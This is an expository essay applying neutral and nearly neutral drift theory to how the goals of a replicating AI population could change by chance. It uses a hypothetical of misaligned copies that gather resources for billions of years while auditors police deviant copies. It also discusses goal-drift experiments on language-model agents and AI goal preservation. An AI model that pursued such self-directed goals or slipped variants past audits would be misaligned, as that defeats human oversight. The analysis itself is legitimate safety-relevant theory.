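# Neutral and Nearly Neutral Drift in the Goals of AI Copies

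## What it would mean for an AI's goals to drift by chance

In population genetics, drift is a change, due to luck alone, in how common an inherited trait is. Some members of a population happen to leave more offspring than others, so their traits spread. Biologists use drift to explain much of how DNA changes over millions of years, and it may also apply to a population of artificial minds. A misaligned AI is one whose goals depart from what its makers intended. If such an AI survived for a very long time as a vast number of copies, each able to make further copies, its goals would pass from copy to copy much as genes pass from parent to offspring. Parts of those goals might then slowly change without any human or machine wanting them to.

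Suppose an AI and its copies plan to spend billions of years gathering matter and energy, making more copies and guarding against deviants, and then to turn everything they hold into solid spheres. A copying error produces one copy that would build cubes instead. Building cubes takes exactly the same resources as building spheres. Until the end, the cube-builder does what every other copy does, so it replicates just as fast, and the auditors who look for deviant copies have no reason to flag it. The difference between the two goals matters to anyone who cares what the universe finally contains, but it has no effect on how many copies the cube-builder leaves.

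The vocabulary for such a case comes from biology and fits AIs fairly well. Heritable content is whatever a copy passes on to the copies made from it. In an AI, this includes the weights set by training and any stored instructions or memories copied with them, but not passing thoughts. A copying error is a heritable difference between a copy and its source, and it produces a variant, a version of some goal detail that differs from the original. A generation is one round of copying, however long it takes. Selection acts on a variant when carrying it changes how many copies a copy leaves. Policing, meaning any process that finds deviant copies and removes, resets or repairs them, therefore counts as selection, because a variant that gets its carriers reset leaves fewer copies, just as one that wastes their energy does. A variant that doesn't affect how many copies its carriers leave is neutral,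 and only drift can make it more or less common. A variant reaches fixation when every copy in the population carries it.

Exact neutrality is a strong requirement. In *Drift*, a chapter on the philosophy of evolutionary theory, Sober (2024) distinguishes strict neutrality, where fitness does not vary, from near neutrality, where a variant may be slightly harmful. For example, cubes might be slightly harder to stack. Whether chance can override such a small disadvantage depends on population size.

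### Ten copies

The standard model of drift is named after Sewall Wright and Ronald Fisher, two founders of population genetics. In the simplest version in *Population genetics* (Iglesias-Ramas, Lipani and Allen, 2024), the population has a fixed size N, every member has one parent, and each new generation comes from drawing N times at random from the old one, with replacement. With ten AI copies, this means picking one of the ten at random, copying it, and repeating until there are ten new copies, with all ten originals available for every draw. The originals are then deleted. One original may be copied three times and another not at all, although nothing distinguishes them.

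If a share x of the population builds cubes, the chance of exactly k cube-builders in the next generation is C(N, k) x^k (1 − x)^(N − k), where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k slots out of N. If one member of a population of ten builds cubes, the next generation has no cube-builders with probability 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. It has exactly one about 39 per cent of the time and two or more the remaining 26 per cent. The average is still one, so the number can change from one generation to the next even though chance favours neither an increase nor a decrease on average.

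One possible run goes like this:

| Generation | Cube-builders out of ten | Chance that cubes vanish in the next generation | Chance that cubes eventually take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 35% | 10% |
| 1 | 2 | 11% | 20% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.6% | 40% |
| 3 | 3 | 2.8% | 30% |
| 4 | 6 | 0.01% | 60% |
| 5 | 8 | almost nil | 80% |
| 6 | 10 | nil | 100% |

By generation 6 no sphere-builders are left to copy, so only a new error could bring spheres back. The last column equals the current share because each living copy is equally likely to be the one whose descendants end up filling the population. A lone cube-builder among ten copies therefore takes over one time in ten, as it did in the table, and dies out the other nine. Surnames can disappear from a population by chance in the same way, and Sober introduces neutral evolution through a model of this process that the Victorian scientist Francis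 Galton helped invent.

Drift is much faster in small populations than in large ones. The variance of a variant's share after one generation is x(1 − x)/N, where x is its current share and N is the number of copies. If ten copies are evenly split between cubes and spheres, a typical swing is about 16 percentage points. Among a million copies, it is about 0.05 percentage points. Iglesias-Ramas and colleagues simulated evenly split populations of various sizes. One variant took over in every run with ten members, while in the largest populations neither had taken over before the simulation stopped. Large populations still change, because they also produce more copying errors. For neutral variants, the additional errors offset the slower drift, so the long-run rate of change equals the rate of copying errors.

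Real AI copies would be unlikely to all replicate at the same time, but the result does not depend on that. In the statistician Patrick Moran's model, a copy of one randomly chosen member replaces another member at each step, and the main predictions are similar.

### Other ways for goals to change

Chance drift is easy to confuse with other kinds of goal change. One way to tell them apart is to imagine history running again with the same environment and the same arguments, but with different luck in which copies replicate. If the population would probably end up with the same new goal, something other than drift caused the change.

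Selection and learning both pass that test. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a population that must adjust after its environment changes. Successful inherited behaviours can spread, individuals can learn and pass on what they have learned, or agents can generate several variants of themselves, evaluate them and keep the best. In all three cases, behaviour changes because some behaviours do better than others, either in actual growth or in an evaluator's judgment. When the evaluator has the wrong target, more search takes the agents to the wrong behaviour faster. A goal can go badly astray this way, but the change has a direction. The model also assumes lineages so large that luck among individuals averages out, so it excludes drift of the cube-and-sphere kind. Persuasion by argument counts as learning, because a copy that reads a persuasive case for cubes has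 a reason to switch, and other copies that read it would tend to switch too.

In research on language models, "goal drift" already has a settled meaning, which is different from drift by chance. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language-model agents manage a simulated stock portfolio. They gave each agent a goal, such as cutting emissions, then sent it emails and news articles that pushed towards a competing one, such as profit. They scored drift from 0 to 1 by how much less of the budget went to stocks that fitted the assigned goal than in a run without pressure. When the assigned goal was profit and the instructions merely stated it, the four models of that period scored between 0.51 and 0.93; with emissions as the goal, they scored between 0.25 and 0.37. This drift happens within a single run, without a population or copying, and under pressure in a particular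 direction.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes a case a little closer to drift by chance. Newer agents in a similar trading simulation mostly held to their goal under pressure, but when they took over the context of a weaker agent that had already strayed, they often strayed too and did not return to the goal. The context passed between agents is heritable in a sense, but pressure caused the original departure and imitation spread it, without any copying error.

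An older and broader usage in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) includes "intrinsification", in which a means such as money becomes an end in itself. That kind of drift depends on agents that keep adapting after training. Chance drift differs most sharply in that it needs no adaptation. A population of frozen models would still drift if copying occasionally went wrong, so freezing the models would not prevent it.

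### Where the theory came from

In 1962 the biologist Emile Zuckerkandl, working under the chemist Linus Pauling, found that the number of differences between two species' haemoglobins tracked how long ago the species had diverged. As *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology* recounts, this regularity was later called the molecular clock. In 1968 the geneticist Kimura, in *Evolutionary Rate at the Molecular Level*, extrapolated from such protein comparisons to the whole mammalian genome and estimated that one DNA letter was replaced about every two years. By an accepted estimate, natural selection could produce only one replacement every 300 generations. Kimura concluded that most of the replacements must be almost neutral and had spread by chance.

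In 1969, Jack King and Thomas Jukes argued for much the same conclusion from a wider body of evidence, in a paper provocatively titled "Non-Darwinian Evolution". They also criticised Kimura's reasoning about the limits of selection. In 1973, Tomoko Ohta extended the theory to slightly harmful mutations. She discusses this work in an interview with Sridhar (2020), *Revisiting Ohta 1973*.

In *Half a Century of Controversy*, Galtier (2024) judges that later work on proteins has clearly refuted the theory's claim that most observable changes are neutral, but has also put the importance of drift beyond dispute. This is enough for the AI case, which requires only that drift is real and that some details are neutral.

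### An analogy few have worked out

Applying any of this to the goals of AI copies is an analogy. Nobody has observed a population of AIs replicating for long enough to test it, and only a handful of authors have discussed similar ideas.

The closest discussions in writing about the far future are informal. *On Value Drift*, a 2018 post by the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes values as having changed over history in something like a random walk with no obvious limit. The post lists "influence drift", random change in how much power various agents hold, among the causes. It also allows that AIs might keep their values in small, insulated, redundantly stored parts. Values protected in this way would change less from within, but the balance of power between AIs with different values could still shift at random.

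In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, the essayist Tomasik discusses a debate with the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano had suggested that owners of capital who pass their values on to machines could keep a constant share of influence. Tomasik replied that some investments win and others lose, and Christiano agreed that the share would be constant only in expectation. As in the ten-copy model, the average stays the same while the actual shares change. Tomasik worries more that the competing values might mutate through evolutionary pressure, faulty self-improvement "or just random change over time".

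Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, borrows directly from Kimura's neutral theory. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has two numbers, one for its score on an alignment test and one for its real value, meaning how much good it does. Only the test score affects which models leave descendants. When Eicher made the two numbers uncorrelated, the average real value of the final beliefs was close to zero (−0.028), with a standard deviation of 0.12 between runs. With perfect correlation, the average rose to about 0.40 and the standard deviation halved. The uncorrelated runs therefore varied considerably but in no consistent direction, as one would expect of a trait that selection does not act on. The simulation shows that the neutral model can be formulated for AI values, but its beliefs are pairs of random numbers,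 so it offers no evidence about how goals are represented in a real system.

The analogy is probably loose. DNA comes in discrete letters, whereas a learned goal may depend on many parts of a network at once, with no single place where "sphere" could become "cube". An AI also has a stake in copying its goals accurately, unlike a genome. Tomasik cites AI theorist Stephen Omohundro's argument that a rational agent will go to great lengths to protect its goals, since a successor with other goals would work against them. But a copy that already wants cubes has the same reason to protect that goal, and if it acted on that reason before the end, the difference would stop being neutral.

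### Three conditions

Chance drift can alter an AI's goals only if three conditions hold. One is that heritable errors still occur. If every copy matched its source perfectly, chance could still eliminate existing variants until one remained, but no new variants would arise. This condition is the most open to doubt because digital systems can detect and correct copying errors better than cells can.

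Some of the goal's content must also make no difference, or almost none, to replication and policing. The cube-builder meets this requirement by assumption. Auditors who compared stored goals line by line, rather than just watching behaviour, would catch it on the first day.

Finally, copying has to go on for long enough. Tomasik quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that an AI that rewrites itself without proof of correctness is bound to fail eventually, because a small independent risk is no longer small when taken a billion times. The same arithmetic applies to copying. If each act of copying has a one-in-a-billion chance of introducing a neutral error, a lineage a billion copyings long has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one. Any error that spreads to the whole population takes further time to do so. In the single-parent model, drift halves the existing variety,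 measured as the chance that two randomly chosen copies differ, in roughly 0.69 × N generations. That is seven generations for ten copies and nearly 700,000 for a million. For a million people, who have two parents each and a generation time of 20 years, Iglesias-Ramas and colleagues put the figure at 28 million years. An AI population might pass through as many generations in days, or hardly copy itself at all once it had settled the space it could reach, so its age in years is a poor measure of how far its goals could have drifted.

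## Changes with no effect: why they accumulate at the rate of copying errors

A new neutral variant is less likely to take over a large population than a small one, but a large population also produces more new variants, and the two effects cancel exactly. Take a population of N copies, each with a single parent. Assume for now that every copying error is neutral and that each act of copying introduces one with probability u. A generation consists of N new copies, so it brings N × u new variants on average. Each variant starts with one carrier, and the descendants of a lone carrier have a 1/N chance of eventually filling the population. The substitution rate, meaning the number of new variants per generation that go on to fixation, is therefore

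N × u × (1/N) = u.

If u, the rate of copying errors, is one in a thousand, ten copies produce a new variant about once every hundred generations, and one in ten of these variants takes over. A million copies produce about a thousand new variants each generation, and one in a million of them takes over. In both populations, the average interval between substitutions is a thousand generations, or 1/u. *Molecular Population Genetics* (Casillas and Barbadilla, 2017) gives the general form of this result.

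Kimura stated the result in a single sentence of the 1968 paper and used it to infer the neutral mutation rate from the rate of replacement. If mammals had replaced one DNA letter about every two years, neutral mutations must have arisen just as often in each line of descent, or roughly two in every sperm or egg. Some biologists of the time thought chance was important only when a few founders started a new population. Kimura compared this to explaining deep valleys by a great flood while refusing to believe in slow erosion. Kimura (1987) later derived the result in full in *Molecular Evolutionary Clock and the Neutral Theory*, step by step for organisms with one set of genes and for those with two, and described the derivation as implicit in the first paper.

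Tracing ancestry backwards in time gives the same answer without any multiplication. If copying continues for long enough, every copy in existence will descend from one of today's copies. Only errors on the line of copying that runs through such shared ancestors can reach fixation. That line is copied once per generation, so it gains errors at rate u regardless of population size. Population size does affect how long it takes for one line to replace the others.

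For the same reason, the population doesn't have to stay the same size. Hua and Bromham (2017), in *Darwinism for the Genomic Age*, simulated populations that nearly doubled or shrank to a tenth of their size over 20 or 200 generations. Neither change significantly affected the neutral substitution rate.

The equality can fail if errors are more likely to spread from some positions in the population than from others. Allen, Sample and colleagues (2015), in *The Molecular Clock of Neutral Evolution Can Be Accelerated or Slowed*, analysed a population in which one hub supplies all the other copies and receives nothing back. Only errors in the hub last, and they always spread to every copy. If nothing replaces the hub, the population acquires no lasting errors. If fresh copies of the hub replace it far more often than they replace the others, the substitution rate can come close to N × u, where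 a generation is the time in which the average position is replaced once. The lining of a mouse's intestine has a similar structure. In each of its small pockets, about five stem cells supply some 250 other cells, so only errors in the stem cells can last.

Allen and colleagues also proved that the rate returns to u if every position turns over equally often, or if each position sends out as many copies as it takes in. An AI that made all its copies from one central store would meet neither condition. Its lasting errors would depend on how often the store itself was recopied, not on the number of copies in the field.

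### When only some errors are neutral

Most errors in a working system probably do some harm. Suppose that a fraction f0 of all errors is neutral and that selection removes the rest. The removed errors never reach fixation, so they drop out of the calculation, and the substitution rate becomes

f0 × u,

where u now counts errors of every kind. To get a rate per year, Kimura divides this by the length of a generation in years.

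The fraction f0 is higher for heritable content that is less constrained by its function. A tightly constrained molecule has a low f0 and changes slowly, and if the constraint loosens, the rate of change should rise. Kimura's example is insulin. Kimura estimates that humans, elephants, sheep, sperm whales and rabbits have each accumulated between one and two changes in it since their common ancestor. Guinea pigs have accumulated about twenty, which Kimura attributes to a loss of constraint in their line.

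For AI copies, auditing would be one of the constraints. If auditors detected and reset 99 of every 100 kinds of error and the remaining kind was neutral, f0 would be 0.01. At one error per thousand copyings, the population would replace a detail every 100,000 generations instead of every thousand. Better auditing slows replacement in proportion to the errors it catches, but replacement stops only if f0 or u reaches zero.

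Helpful errors would follow a different rule. Their chance of fixation depends on how large an advantage they give, so when a larger population produces more of them, each one's chance doesn't fall enough to cancel the increase. Kimura shows that their substitution rate is proportional to the product of the effective population size, the size of the advantage and the frequency of such errors. That product would have to stay constant for helpful changes to accumulate at a constant rate, whereas neutral changes require only a constant supply of neutral errors.

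### Why the clock should be a Poisson clock

Neutral errors occur at a constant average rate but at irregular intervals. Each act of copying has a small, independent chance of producing one, so the total over many copies follows the Poisson distribution. If the average number of neutral errors after t generations is λ = f0 × u × t, the chance of exactly m errors is e^(−λ) λ^m / m!. The variance equals the mean, so a lineage expected to have 100 changes will typically have between 90 and 110, and one expected to have 10,000 will typically be within 100 of that figure, or 1 per cent. The clock is therefore unreliable over short periods but quite accurate over long ones.

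The prediction depends on f0 staying the same as changes accumulate. Raval (2007), in *Molecular Clock on a Neutral Network*, examined what happens if it varies. In this model, all the equally good versions of a molecule form a network, with a link between any two that are one error apart, so a version with more links has more harmless errors available to it. Raval proved that the count of changes is exactly Poisson only if every version has the same number of links, and otherwise has a variance above its mean. *Evolution on neutral networks accelerates the ticking rate of the molecular clock* (2013) shows that the average rate can change too, with neutral changes speeding up while a population remains on such a network.

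*A simple, general result for the variance of substitution number* (2016) notes that molecular clocks in real genomes usually vary more than a Poisson distribution predicts. The excess may matter less for a vast population of AIs. In simulated proteins, *Molecular clock in neutral protein evolution* (Wilke, 2004) found that this excess shrank as the product of population size and mutation rate grew.

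### A population that changes without moving together

The substitution rate gives the average interval between takeovers, but each takeover can last far longer. Kimura (1970), in *The length of time required for a selectively neutral mutant*, derived the distribution of takeover times for organisms with two sets of genes, excluding the many variants that die out. The average is 4Ne generations and the standard deviation is about 2.15Ne, where Ne is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population that would drift as much as the real one. With one parent per copy, both figures halve, so a successful variant takes about 2Ne generations to take over, with a standard deviation of about 1.1Ne.

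If Ne equals the number of copies, a neutral variant that eventually spreads to every copy takes about 20 generations to do so among ten copies and two million among a million. At one error per thousand copyings, the million copies still average one substitution every thousand generations, because about two thousand variants that will eventually reach every copy are spreading at any one time, along with many more that will disappear.

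The million copies would vary far more than the ten. Raval notes that a population moves from one version to the next together only if N × u is far below 1. N × u is 0.01 for the ten copies, which are all identical most of the time, and 1,000 for the million. Iglesias-Ramas and colleagues calculate how much variety remains when errors create it as fast as drift removes it. In the one-parent version of their formula, the chance that two randomly chosen copies differ settles at 2Nu / (1 + 2Nu), which is about 2 per cent for ten copies and 99.95 per cent for a million.

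In the same model, two random copies in a population of N have their most recent common ancestor N generations back, on average. In the population of a million, each copy's line has therefore gained about a thousand errors since the split, so the two copies differ in about two thousand details.

In an even larger population, errors accumulate with almost no fixation. Suppose a trillion identical copies start copying themselves, again with one neutral error per thousand copyings, and continue for a million generations. A new variant would need around two trillion generations to reach fixation, so practically none has done so. Yet every lineage has been copied a million times and has gained about a thousand errors. If these errors fall at random among a million details, about 99.9 per cent of copies still have the original version of any given detail. Someone checking one detail at a time would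 see almost no change, although none of the trillion copies would still match the original in full.

The copies in such a population diverge, each with its own small departures from the original goal. When ten copies finish gathering resources and start building, they will probably all build spheres or all build cubes. A trillion copies would build a mixture, in proportions that depend on how far the average lineage had drifted. A larger population therefore keeps the original goal from being completely replaced for a very long time, but it does not make any individual copy more faithful.

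### Saturation

The calculations so far treat every error as changing a different detail. But any goal has a limited number of details, so errors will eventually alter details that have already changed, and some will undo earlier errors.

The simplest case is a detail with two versions, spheres and cubes, which errors flip in either direction with probability u per generation. A lineage matches its ancestor if the number of flips since then is even. The number of flips follows a Poisson distribution with mean ut, and the chance that such a number is even is

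½ (1 + e^(−2ut)).

The chance that a copy matches its original starts at 1 and falls towards one half. Two copies that separated t generations ago are 2t generations of copying apart, so their chance of matching each other falls twice as fast.

| Average flips per lineage (ut) | Lineage matches its ancestor | Two separated lineages match each other | Information about the ancestor, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
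| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 90.9% | 83.5% | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 68.4% | 56.8% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 56.8% | 50.9% | 0.013 |
| 2 | 50.9% | 50.0% | 0.0002 |

Once a detail has flipped twice on average, its present version is almost useless as a guide to the original. Changes continue at the same rate, but they no longer take the copy further from the original, a state called saturation. If a detail has k possible versions and errors lead to each of the others equally often, the chance that it matches the original falls to 1/k. A preference among a hundred shapes would therefore end up with a 1 per cent chance of being the original one.

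Biologists have to correct for saturation when they compare species. Kimura estimates the true number of changes between two proteins as −n × ln(1 − D/n), where n is the number of positions and D the number that differ. One of the two chains in human haemoglobin differs from a rabbit's at 25 of 141 positions, which gives an estimate of 27 or 28 changes. If 120 positions differed, the estimate would be nearly 270. Close to saturation, the estimate becomes very sensitive to small changes in D.

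The last column of the table gives mutual information, which measures how much one learns, on average, about one thing by observing another. The figures assume that spheres and cubes were equally likely at the start. Sober and Steel (2014), in *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes*, prove that mutual information must shrink towards zero exponentially fast for a very broad class of processes, those that meet two conditions. The next state must depend only on the present state, and there must be some fixed number of steps in which the system can get from any state to any other with at least some positive minimum probability. A second theorem establishes that extra steps in a single chain can never increase the information about its start. Sober and Steel remark that these results would hold even for disembodied spirits that changed by chance, so the results apply whether a lineage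 consists of cells or software.

Drift without errors would not satisfy the second condition. Without errors, a population that consists entirely of cube-builders can't return to spheres, so its uniformity remains evidence about its past forever. Under pure drift, a population in which every copy builds cubes is 19 times more probable if 95 per cent of copies built cubes at some earlier time than if 5 per cent did, however long ago that was. All information about the starting point is therefore lost only if errors keep occurring.

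Selection can speed up or slow down the loss of information about a population's past. If selection favours cubes, we can infer less about the past of a population of cube-builders than we could under drift, because cubes would probably have taken over from almost any starting point. We can infer more than under drift when selection favours whichever version is in the majority. Policing that reset every copy to match most of its neighbours would be selection of this kind. It would tend to preserve an original majority, but it would protect a new majority just as well if one formed.

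Many lineages together can also preserve information that each of them has nearly lost. Sober and Steel point out that branching creates new lines of descent, each with some trace of the ancestor, and that this can offset the losses within each line. In the cloud of copies, if N lineages have been separate since the start, the share that matches the original exceeds the share that doesn't by e^(−2ut) on average, with random scatter of about 1/√N. The majority version remains a good guide to the original until ut reaches roughly a quarter of the natural logarithm of N. For a trillion lineages this limit is about 7, well past the point at which any single copy is uninformative. A million times more lineages would raise it only to about 10. An archived original would avoid this limit only if it did not change itself. Sober and Steel make the same point about fossils, which also degrade.

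### When errors favour one direction

Errors need not turn spheres into cubes as often as cubes into spheres. Let a be the chance per generation that an error turns a sphere-builder's goal into cubes, and b the chance of the reverse. If a fraction f of lineages currently favours cubes, that fraction changes by a(1 − f) − bf per generation. It stops changing when the two terms are equal, which happens at

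f = a / (a + b).

If errors towards cubes are ten times as common as errors towards spheres, about 91 per cent of lineages end up building cubes, whatever they built at the start. If one population starts with only sphere-builders and another with only cube-builders, the difference in their shares of cube-builders shrinks in proportion to e^(−(a+b)t), where a and b are the rates of error per generation towards cubes and towards spheres, and t is the number of generations. With a at one in a thousand and b at one in ten thousand, the difference halves about every 630 generations. In a small population whose members change goals together, the whole population builds cubes about 91 per cent of the time.

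In the extreme case, nothing reverses a copying error, so every lineage eventually loses the original version, even though neither version ever has an advantage in replication. Iglesias-Ramas and colleagues use this case to estimate how quickly mutation alone can transform a population. They get a timescale of 1/u generations, where u is the mutation rate, or about a million generations for a typical human gene.

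This kind of bias can arise even if the underlying errors are unbiased. Suppose three switches determine which shape a copy builds. It builds spheres if all three are off and cubes in any of the other seven settings. Each switch flips on and off equally often, and no setting affects replication. Raval shows that if a population moves together through a connected set of neutral versions, it eventually becomes equally likely to have any of them. The probability that it builds spheres is therefore eventually one in eight. Any error in the sphere setting produces a cube-builder, while most errors in the cube settings produce another cube setting.

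If only a few of the many settings that fare equally well under selection and policing encode a precise goal, neutral errors will usually lead away from that goal and seldom back. The outcome would then be partly predictable. If history ran again with different luck, the same kinds of goal would tend to win because of how errors arise and how many settings encode each goal. Nobody has measured either of these factors for a learned goal spread across billions of network weights.

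## Slightly harmful changes and the size of the population

Kimura's original theory divided most errors into those that made no difference and those that selection removed. In 1973 Ohta added the many errors in between, which do a little harm but can still spread by luck. Under this extension, the nearly neutral theory, slightly harmful changes accumulate faster in small populations, where luck more easily overrides a small disadvantage. Neutral changes accumulate at the same rate in populations of any size.

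Ohta arrived at the theory through a puzzle about generation length. If neutral errors arise at a constant rate per generation, fast-breeding animals should accumulate more changes per year than slow-breeding ones. Yet proteins seemed to change at about the same rate per year in both. Ohta saw that fast breeders tend to live in larger populations. If most protein changes are slightly harmful, selection removes more of them in larger populations, which partly cancels the effect of the extra generations. In the interview with Sridhar, she calls this perhaps "a small eureka".

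The idea met resistance. Ohta had already put it forward in a 1971 paper with Kimura, who was unhappy about the slightly harmful changes, and she sent the 1973 paper to *Nature* without showing it to him. Some critics objected that genes would deteriorate. Others thought such small differences in fitness could not have any effect. Kimura's formula for the probability of fixation shows when these differences do have an effect.

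### The chance that a harmful variant takes over

The selection coefficient, s, is the proportion by which a variant raises or lowers replication per generation. If cube-builders leave 99 copies for every 100 that sphere-builders leave, s is −0.01, whether the missing copy was never built or the auditors reset it.

In a population where each copy has one parent, a variant that starts with a single carrier reaches fixation with probability

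(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ne·s)).

This version assumes that the effective population size, Ne, equals the number of copies, N. If the two differ, the exponent in the top line becomes −2s × Ne/N.

The exponentials come from a quantity that stays constant on average. Let n be the number of cube-builders, and consider e^(−2sn). Selection tends to lower this quantity, whether cubes are helpful or harmful. Random variation in n tends to raise its average, because the exponential curve bends upwards. For small s the two effects cancel. The quantity starts at e^(−2s), when there is one cube-builder. It ends at 1 if cube-builders die out, or at e^(−2Ne·s) if they take over. If P is the probability of a takeover, then

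e^(−2s) = (1 − P) + P × e^(−2Ne·s),

and solving for P gives the formula.

The numerator is the chance that a helpful variant would become fixed in an unlimited population. For small s it is about 2s, so a variant with a 1 per cent advantage becomes fixed only about 2 per cent of the time. Bad luck usually eliminates it while it is still rare. The denominator corrects for the limited size of a real population. For a clearly helpful variant in a large population, it is close to 1 and has little effect. For a harmful variant, both the numerator and the denominator are negative, and the denominator's magnitude grows exponentially with population size, so the chance of fixation falls towards zero.

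At s = 0 the formula becomes 0/0, but as s approaches 0 from either side, its value approaches 1/Ne, the neutral result. Ohta told Sridhar she knew from earlier work that the probability was continuous around zero. A variant that is very slightly harmful must therefore behave almost like a neutral one.

Suppose cube-builders leave 1 per cent fewer copies. Among ten copies, a lone cube-builder has a 9.1 per cent chance of taking over, compared with 10 per cent if cubes were neutral. Among a hundred copies, its chance is 0.32 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Among a thousand, it is about one in 24 billion instead of one in a thousand.

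### A soft threshold

The rate at which harmful variants reach fixation is this probability multiplied by the number that arise in each generation. Let S = 2Ne × |s|, where |s| is the size of the disadvantage. For small s, harmful variants replace the original at a rate of

S / (e^S − 1)

relative to neutral variants that arise equally often. Good and Desai (2014), in *Deleterious passengers in adapting populations*, derive the same result for organisms that never recombine, meaning that they never mix heritable content from two parents. For helpful variants, the corresponding ratio is S / (1 − e^(−S)).

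| S | Ne, if the variant changes replication by 1 in 10,000 | Harmful variants, relative to neutral | Helpful variants, relative to neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 500 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 2,500 | 0.77 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 0.58 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 0.31 | 2.31 |
| 5 | 25,000 | 0.034 | 5.03 |
| 10 | 50,000 | 0.00045 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 100,000 | 0.00000004 | 20.0 |

Biologists often treat |s| = 1/(2Ne), where S equals 1, as the boundary between variants that drift controls and those that selection controls. Good and Desai explain this boundary by comparing how long selection and drift take. Selection removes a harmful variant in roughly 1/|s| generations, while drift takes a number of generations proportional to Ne to carry a variant to fixation. If selection takes much longer than drift, the variant can spread to every copy before its disadvantage has much effect, but if selection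 is much faster, the variant disappears first.

The rate at which harmful variants accumulate falls gradually across the boundary. It is still 58 per cent of the neutral rate at S = 1 and 7 per cent at S = 4. McCandlish, Epstein and Plotkin (2013), in *Formal properties of the probability of fixation*, consider any exact cutoff arbitrary and mention one definition of near neutrality that requires S to be far below 2 and another that allows it to reach 4.

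McCandlish and colleagues also show that the helpful rate exceeds the harmful rate by exactly S. They interpret S as the part of the helpful rate that would remain in an infinite population, and the rest as due to chance. At S = 0.1, chance accounts for about nine tenths of the helpful changes and all of the harmful ones.

The effect of a given level of policing therefore depends on Ne, which can be far smaller than the number of copies. Suppose that building cubes uses no resources, but auditors find and reset one cube-builder in a million each generation. With an Ne of 1,000, S is 0.002 and cubes spread almost exactly as if there were no auditors. With an Ne of 10 million, S is 20 and a takeover by cubes is about 24 million times rarer than without audits.

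### When errors differ in cost

Real errors vary in how much harm they do. The calculation for neutral changes assumed that a fixed fraction of errors, f0, escaped selection. When some errors are slightly harmful, the fraction that effectively escapes depends on population size. It equals the average of S/(e^S − 1) over the whole range of harm.

In 1979 Kimura published a model of this kind, in which the harm done by errors follows a gamma distribution. The distribution's shape parameter, β, determines how tightly the values cluster near zero. When β is 1, the distribution is exponential, as in Ohta's 1977 model. A smaller β means that more errors do almost no harm. No error in Kimura's model is strictly neutral, but the mildest do too little harm to matter, given the size of the population. The biologist Adam Eyre-Walker calls such errors "effectively neutral" in a letter posted in the forum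 thread *Correcting a Quote Mine on Deleterious Mutations*.

In a large population, nearly all harmful substitutions come from errors that reduce replication by less than a few times 1/(2Ne). The fraction of errors this small is proportional to Ne^(−β), so the substitution rate falls in the same proportion. If β is one half, a population must be four times as large to halve the rate. The table gives the rate relative to neutral when the average error reduces replication by 0.1 per cent.

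| Ne | Every error costs 0.1% | Exponential spread (β = 1) | Gamma spread with β = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 31% | 47% | 55% |
| 100,000 | practically nil | 0.8% | 6.5% |
| 10 million | practically nil | 0.008% | 0.65% |
| 1 billion | practically nil | 0.00008% | 0.065% |

McCandlish and colleagues prove that the rate at which harmful changes spread through a population is generally underestimated, and never overestimated, when it is calculated from their average harm alone. This is because the mildest changes are the ones that spread, and the average doesn't show how many of them there are. In large populations, the calculation would suggest that harmful changes stop spreading altogether.

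Estimates for animals suggest that harmful mutations vary widely in how harmful they are. *Mitochondrial DNA Sequence Diversity in Mammals* uses a β of 0.45 for the DNA in mammals' mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy. *Isolating selective from non-selective forces using site frequency ratios* lists an estimate of 0.35 for fruit flies in Zambia. At that value, a millionfold increase in Ne would reduce the rate of harmful substitutions only about 126-fold.

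That extrapolation depends on the mildest errors, which are the hardest to measure. *Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process* (2021), a draft book chapter, says that biologists do not know what fraction of mutations have effects below one in 100,000, let alone one in 100 million. The fruit-fly estimates also include fits to a lognormal curve, which has far fewer errors with effects extremely close to zero. Under that curve, the rate would eventually fall faster than any fixed power of Ne.

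For AI goals, the outcome could depend on the unknown part of the distribution. If every alternative to spheres reduced fitness by at least one part in a billion, harmful substitutions would become exponentially rare once Ne rose well above 500 million. If the reductions extended smoothly down to zero, harmful substitutions would continue at a slowly falling rate however large the population became. If some alternatives did not reduce fitness, the overall substitution rate could never fall below the rate at which those neutral errors occur.

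### Why decline need not continue for ever

Ohta's critics objected that a steady supply of slightly harmful substitutions seemed to imply endless decline. Kimura's 1979 paper, which the forum thread quotes, put the loss of fitness at perhaps one part in 10 million per generation. If that rate stayed constant and nothing offset the loss, a population would lose 63 per cent of its fitness in 10 million generations. Kimura thought that a helpful substitution every few hundred generations would easily make up for the loss.

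The decline also seems endless because of an assumption about the supply of errors. In what biologists call a shift model, the range of possible errors moves down with the population after every harmful substitution, so the next error is as likely to make things worse as the last one was, however bad they have become. Gillespie writes in *On Ohta Hypothesis* that later work had shown shift models to be biologically unreasonable.

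From 1990 to 1992, Ohta and her colleague Tachida developed an alternative, the fixed model, in which the fitness of each possible version stays the same. In this model, a population that has drifted to a poor version has more ways to improve and fewer ways to get worse, so selection opposes further decline more effectively as the damage grows.

The simplest example is a detail with only two versions. Let a and b again be the chances of an error towards cubes and back, and suppose that cube-builders now replicate slightly less well. Populations switch from spheres to cubes at a rate of a × S/(e^S − 1), and from cubes back to spheres at b × S/(1 − e^(−S)). In the long run, the two kinds of switch become equally common, when the fraction of such details in the worse state is

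a / (a + b × e^S).

*Effect of drift, selection and recombination on the equilibrium frequency* (John and Jain, 2013) gives an equivalent formula. When S is zero, it reduces to a/(a + b), the result for neutral errors that are more common in one direction. If errors towards cubes are ten times as common as the reverse, the share in the worse state is 91 per cent when S is zero, 79 per cent when S is 1, 6 per cent when S is 5 and 0.05 per cent when S is 10. Even if errors towards cubes were a million times as common, an S of about 14 would keep half the details on spheres.

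At this balance, replication no longer declines on average, but the details keep changing. Harmful substitutions and repairs simply occur equally often.

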